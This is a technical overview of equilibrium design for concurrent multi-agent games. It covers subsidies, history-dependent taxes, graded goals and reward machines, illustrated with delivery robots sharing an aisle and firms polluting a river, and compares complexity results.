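*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that maximise their long-run average payoff. Before the game starts, the principal publishes a table listing each agent's subsidy in each state. The budget limits the sum of the table's entries, not the total the principal pays out, so an entry of 1 uses one unit of budget even if the agent collects it forever.

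In an example from *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a 3 × 2 grid. Each move costs 1 and each delivery earns 3. The quickest trip takes two moves through either of the two middle cells, so each robot averages 0.5 per move. If both always use the same middle cell, they meet on every trip, and neither can earn more by switching. The principal can prevent this by adding 1 to the first robot's reward for each delivery through one middle cell, and 1 to the second robot's reward for each delivery through the other. Each robot then averages 1 per move on its own route and less on any other. They may still meet a few times at the start, because a finite number of early moves doesn't affect a long-run average.

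In an endless game, agents can also keep each other to a plan by threatening punishment. If one agent deviates, the others can switch to strategies that minimise the payoff it can still secure, called its punishment value. A run is an equilibrium outcome if no agent can deviate to a state where its punishment value is higher than its average payoff on the run. To solve the weak version, the algorithm guesses a subsidy table and the punishing strategies, removes the moves that would give an agent a reason to deviate, and searches for a run that satisfies the formula and gives every agent a high enough payoff.

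Gutierrez and colleagues include a budget because unlimited money would make some of these problems trivial. In the weak version, the principal could add payments until each agent earned the same in every state, and every run would then be an equilibrium.

### What taxes can and cannot change

Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, give each agent an LTL goal of its own. Each agent puts this goal first and only then tries to keep its costs down. Its utility for a run is

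u = 1 + c\* − C if the run satisfies its goal, and −C otherwise

where C is its average cost per step, including taxes, and c\* is the highest cost it could incur in one step. An agent that achieves its goal therefore gets at least 1, and one that fails gets at most 0. The principal can add taxes to any combination of state and actions, but it cannot change the goals.

Suppose two delivery robots share a narrow aisle. In each round, each robot either drives through the aisle at no cost or takes a detour that costs 2. Either route completes a delivery, and each robot's goal is to deliver infinitely often. If both use the aisle, they scrape each other, which affects neither their goals nor their costs. The principal's formula is "always ¬scrape". Without taxes, each robot can keep its average cost at 0 by always using the aisle, so in every equilibrium they scrape in every round.

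The principal could charge both robots 3 whenever they scrape. Taking turns in the aisle is then an equilibrium, with an average cost of 1 each. But the robots could also take turns except in every tenth round, when both enter the aisle, for an average cost of 1.2 each. This is also an equilibrium if each robot threatens to use the aisle in every round after a deviation, because deviating then costs at least 2 per round. A higher tax makes scrapes rarer in such equilibria but doesn't eliminate them.

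Taxing only robot 1, at 3 for each use of the aisle, works better. From some round on, robot 1 always takes the detour and robot 2 has the aisle to itself. But neither this nor any other fixed tax can guarantee "always ¬scrape". Adding a single scrape at the beginning of any equilibrium without scrapes gives another equilibrium, because the averages stay the same and still no robot gains by deviating.

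A tax that depends on the history solves the problem. The principal charges nothing until the first scrape, then charges both robots 3 in every round. A robot that always takes the detour never scrapes and has a cost of only 2 per round, which is less than the tax, so no equilibrium contains a scrape. Taking turns is still an equilibrium, and the principal collects no tax in it. Hyland and colleagues use a similar two-agent game to prove that history-dependent taxes are strictly more powerful than fixed ones in the strong version.

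No tax can stop an agent from pursuing a goal that it can achieve by itself. Suppose robot 1 also scans shelves in the aisle, so its goal is to go there infinitely often, while the principal wants the aisle empty from some point on. Robot 1 will keep going back whatever the tax. If each visit is taxed at 3, it can always pay less by going less often, for example every 1,000 rounds instead of every 100. No finite-state strategy minimises the tax, so the taxed game has no equilibrium.

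Taxes can fail even when the principal's wishes don't conflict with any agent's goal. Suppose the robots meet head-on in a wider aisle, where they can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Each robot's goal is never to scrape, and the principal wants both to keep right. That is an equilibrium, so the weak version has a solution. But both keeping left is also an equilibrium, and no tax can remove it, because a robot that switched sides alone would scrape. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, proves that history-dependent taxes cannot remove an equilibrium exactly when every agent achieves its goal in it and any agent that changed the run alone would lose its goal.

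In the weak version, history-dependent taxes achieve no more than fixed ones. A fixed tax can raise all costs to the same level, so that only the agents' goals matter, and no tax can create an equilibrium that the cost-free game lacks. The principal therefore only has to check whether its formula holds in some equilibrium of the cost-free game. But the levelling tax may be expensive for the agents, who pay it even when they behave as the principal wishes.

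In the strong version, the principal must give at least one agent an incentive to deviate from each bad equilibrium. Hyland and colleagues describe when a single scheme can remove a finite set of bad equilibria. In each equilibrium, some agent must be able to change the run without giving up a goal it achieves. The deviations must also never form a cycle for any one agent, because that agent would then have to prefer a run to itself. The 2023 proof assumed that such a scheme can leave all other runs untaxed, so that the good equilibria survive. Hyland later proved this for finite sets of bad equilibria. The set is finite if the agents' memory is bounded, but in general it is infinite.

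### Goals that agents can satisfy to a degree

*Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) replaces true-or-false goals with formulas whose values range from −1 to 1. The value of "always φ" is the lowest value φ takes at any step, and the value of "eventually φ" is the highest. The formulas can also compare and subtract quantities, so a goal can be a firm's income after tax.

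In the main example, two firms and a village share a river. In each round, a firm gets a payoff of 0.4 if it discharges its waste water untreated and 0.2 if it treats it first. The river gets one level dirtier if both firms discharge untreated water, stays the same if only one does, and gets one level cleaner if neither does. Once it is k levels dirtier than at the start, it is ruined for good. Without taxes, there is an equilibrium in which both firms discharge untreated water in every round and ruin the river after k rounds.

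To keep the river perfectly clean, a regulator needs at least one firm to clean in every round. A fixed tax on one firm is unfair, and a fixed tax on both makes them clean more than necessary. The paper recommends taxing the firms in alternate rounds as fair and efficient. But each firm's goal in the example is "always (income − tax)", which counts only its worst round, so a firm that cleans every other round does no better than one that always cleans. The scheme benefits the firms only if they care about their average income.

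The method adds the incentive designer to the game as an extra player, who chooses incentives just before the agents act. An algorithm then checks a formula stating that some designer strategy makes the objective reach the required value in every equilibrium among the agents. The method also handles equilibria other than Nash equilibria, namely those in dominant strategies and those that withstand deviations by groups of up to m agents. Incentives must be multiples of a fixed step, such as whole percentage points for a tax rate, so that the designer has a finite number of choices.

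The "all equilibria" test, as defined in the paper, doesn't require an equilibrium to exist, so a scheme that eliminates every equilibrium passes. A designer should therefore also run the "some equilibrium" test on the finished scheme.

The table compares the complexity of finding incentives for Nash equilibria. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for formulas such as "if requests recur forever, so do replies". Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems would be in NP for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step. The classes 2EXPTIME and 3EXPTIME allow doubly and triply exponential time.

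| What agents want | Incentives | Some equilibrium | All equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| High average payoff | Fixed subsidies for an LTL task | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| High average payoff | Fixed subsidies for a GR(1) task | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Own LTL goal first, then low cost | History-dependent taxes | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard, no matching upper bound known |
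| High value of a graded formula | Fixed | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| High value of a graded formula | History-dependent | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard, in 3EXPTIME |

Agents with logical goals are harder to steer because it is harder to work out how the others could punish a deviation. For an agent that maximises an average, strategies without memory are enough to do this. According to *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, the first two rows stay the same if the principal also requires a minimum level of utilitarian or egalitarian welfare for the agents.

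### Reward machines

*Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) lets subsidies depend on the history of the game. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the states of the game and pays each agent an amount that depends on the game's current state and the machine's memory. The designer wants to raise its own average payoff, net of subsidies, rather than satisfy a logical formula, and it can pay out at most a fixed amount per step.

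Their example has only one robot, which should carry goods from t to m. It can reach m through corridor l or corridor r, which is under maintenance, and it returns directly from m to t. The designer earns 2 when the robot is at m, 1 at l and nothing elsewhere. The robot has no preferences, so in the worst equilibrium it moves back and forth between t and r, and the designer gets 0. A payment of 1 for reaching m through l makes the robot repeat t, l, m, which gives the designer an average of (0 + 1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 2/3 per step. This scheme requires memory, because the payment at m depends on which corridor the robot took. The best fixed subsidy, with the same limit of 1 per step, guarantees only 1/3.

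The designer does even better by paying for every second delivery, which gives it 5/6. Paying for every kth delivery gives 1 − 1/(3k), which increases with k, so no finite machine is best. Najib and Perelli therefore look for approximate solutions. The example also assumes that the robot responds to any difference in its average income, however small. At k = 1,000 it earns only 1/3,000 per step, so even a tiny saving from using corridor r would outweigh its income.

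Their procedure for improving the best equilibrium runs in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. The corresponding procedure for the worst equilibrium is wrong because it searches for the designer's lowest payoff over all equilibria and all reward machines, when it should choose the machine whose worst equilibrium is best for the designer. In the delivery example, it would find a machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step while the robot moves between t and r, which leaves the designer with −1. It would then report that no improvement is possible, although the first machine above guarantees 2/3.

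### Can the principal rely on equilibrium?

Even the strong version guarantees nothing if the agents follow strategies from different equilibria. In the narrow aisle, under the history-dependent tax, it is an equilibrium for one robot always to use the aisle and the other always to take the detour, whichever robot gets the aisle. If each robot expects to be the one using the aisle, they scrape in the first round. A designer might prefer to charge only robot 1, even though this is less fair, because the detour is then best for robot 1 whatever robot 2 does.

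Mistakes are a problem too. If a wheel slips and the robots scrape once, both pay 3 in every later round, whatever they do, so they have no reason to avoid each other and will scrape every time. The principal can fix this by charging robot 1 an extra 3 for each use of the aisle after the first scrape.

Finding an equilibrium may also take more computation than real agents can manage. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) proves that, in finite-horizon games with chance, even checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete. The second half of Hyland's thesis replaces perfectly rational agents with ones that weigh utility against the mental effort of departing from their prior beliefs and habits.

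The principal also has to know the agents' goals. Suppose robot 1 has an unstated goal of using the aisle in every round. If the principal taxes only robot 1, it pays and stays in the aisle, while robot 2 also drives through untaxed, so they scrape forever. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) relaxes the related assumption that agents can rank every pair of outcomes. It computes equilibria for such agents but does not design incentives.

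All these incentive methods assume that the agents see the full state. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that games with average payoffs are undecidable in general when players have imperfect information, so their algorithm can't simply be extended to agents with noisy sensors. Hyland's thesis covers two related topics: a principal that observes only some of the variables in a one-shot game, and "free-energy equilibria", a solution concept for agents with limited rationality and partial observation.

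Noise in the principal's observations can be just as damaging. Suppose its scrape detector gives a false alarm once in 1,000 rounds on average. However carefully the robots drive, a false alarm will eventually trigger the permanent tax. Robots that care only about their long-run average cost therefore have no reason to avoid scraping, even before the first alarm.
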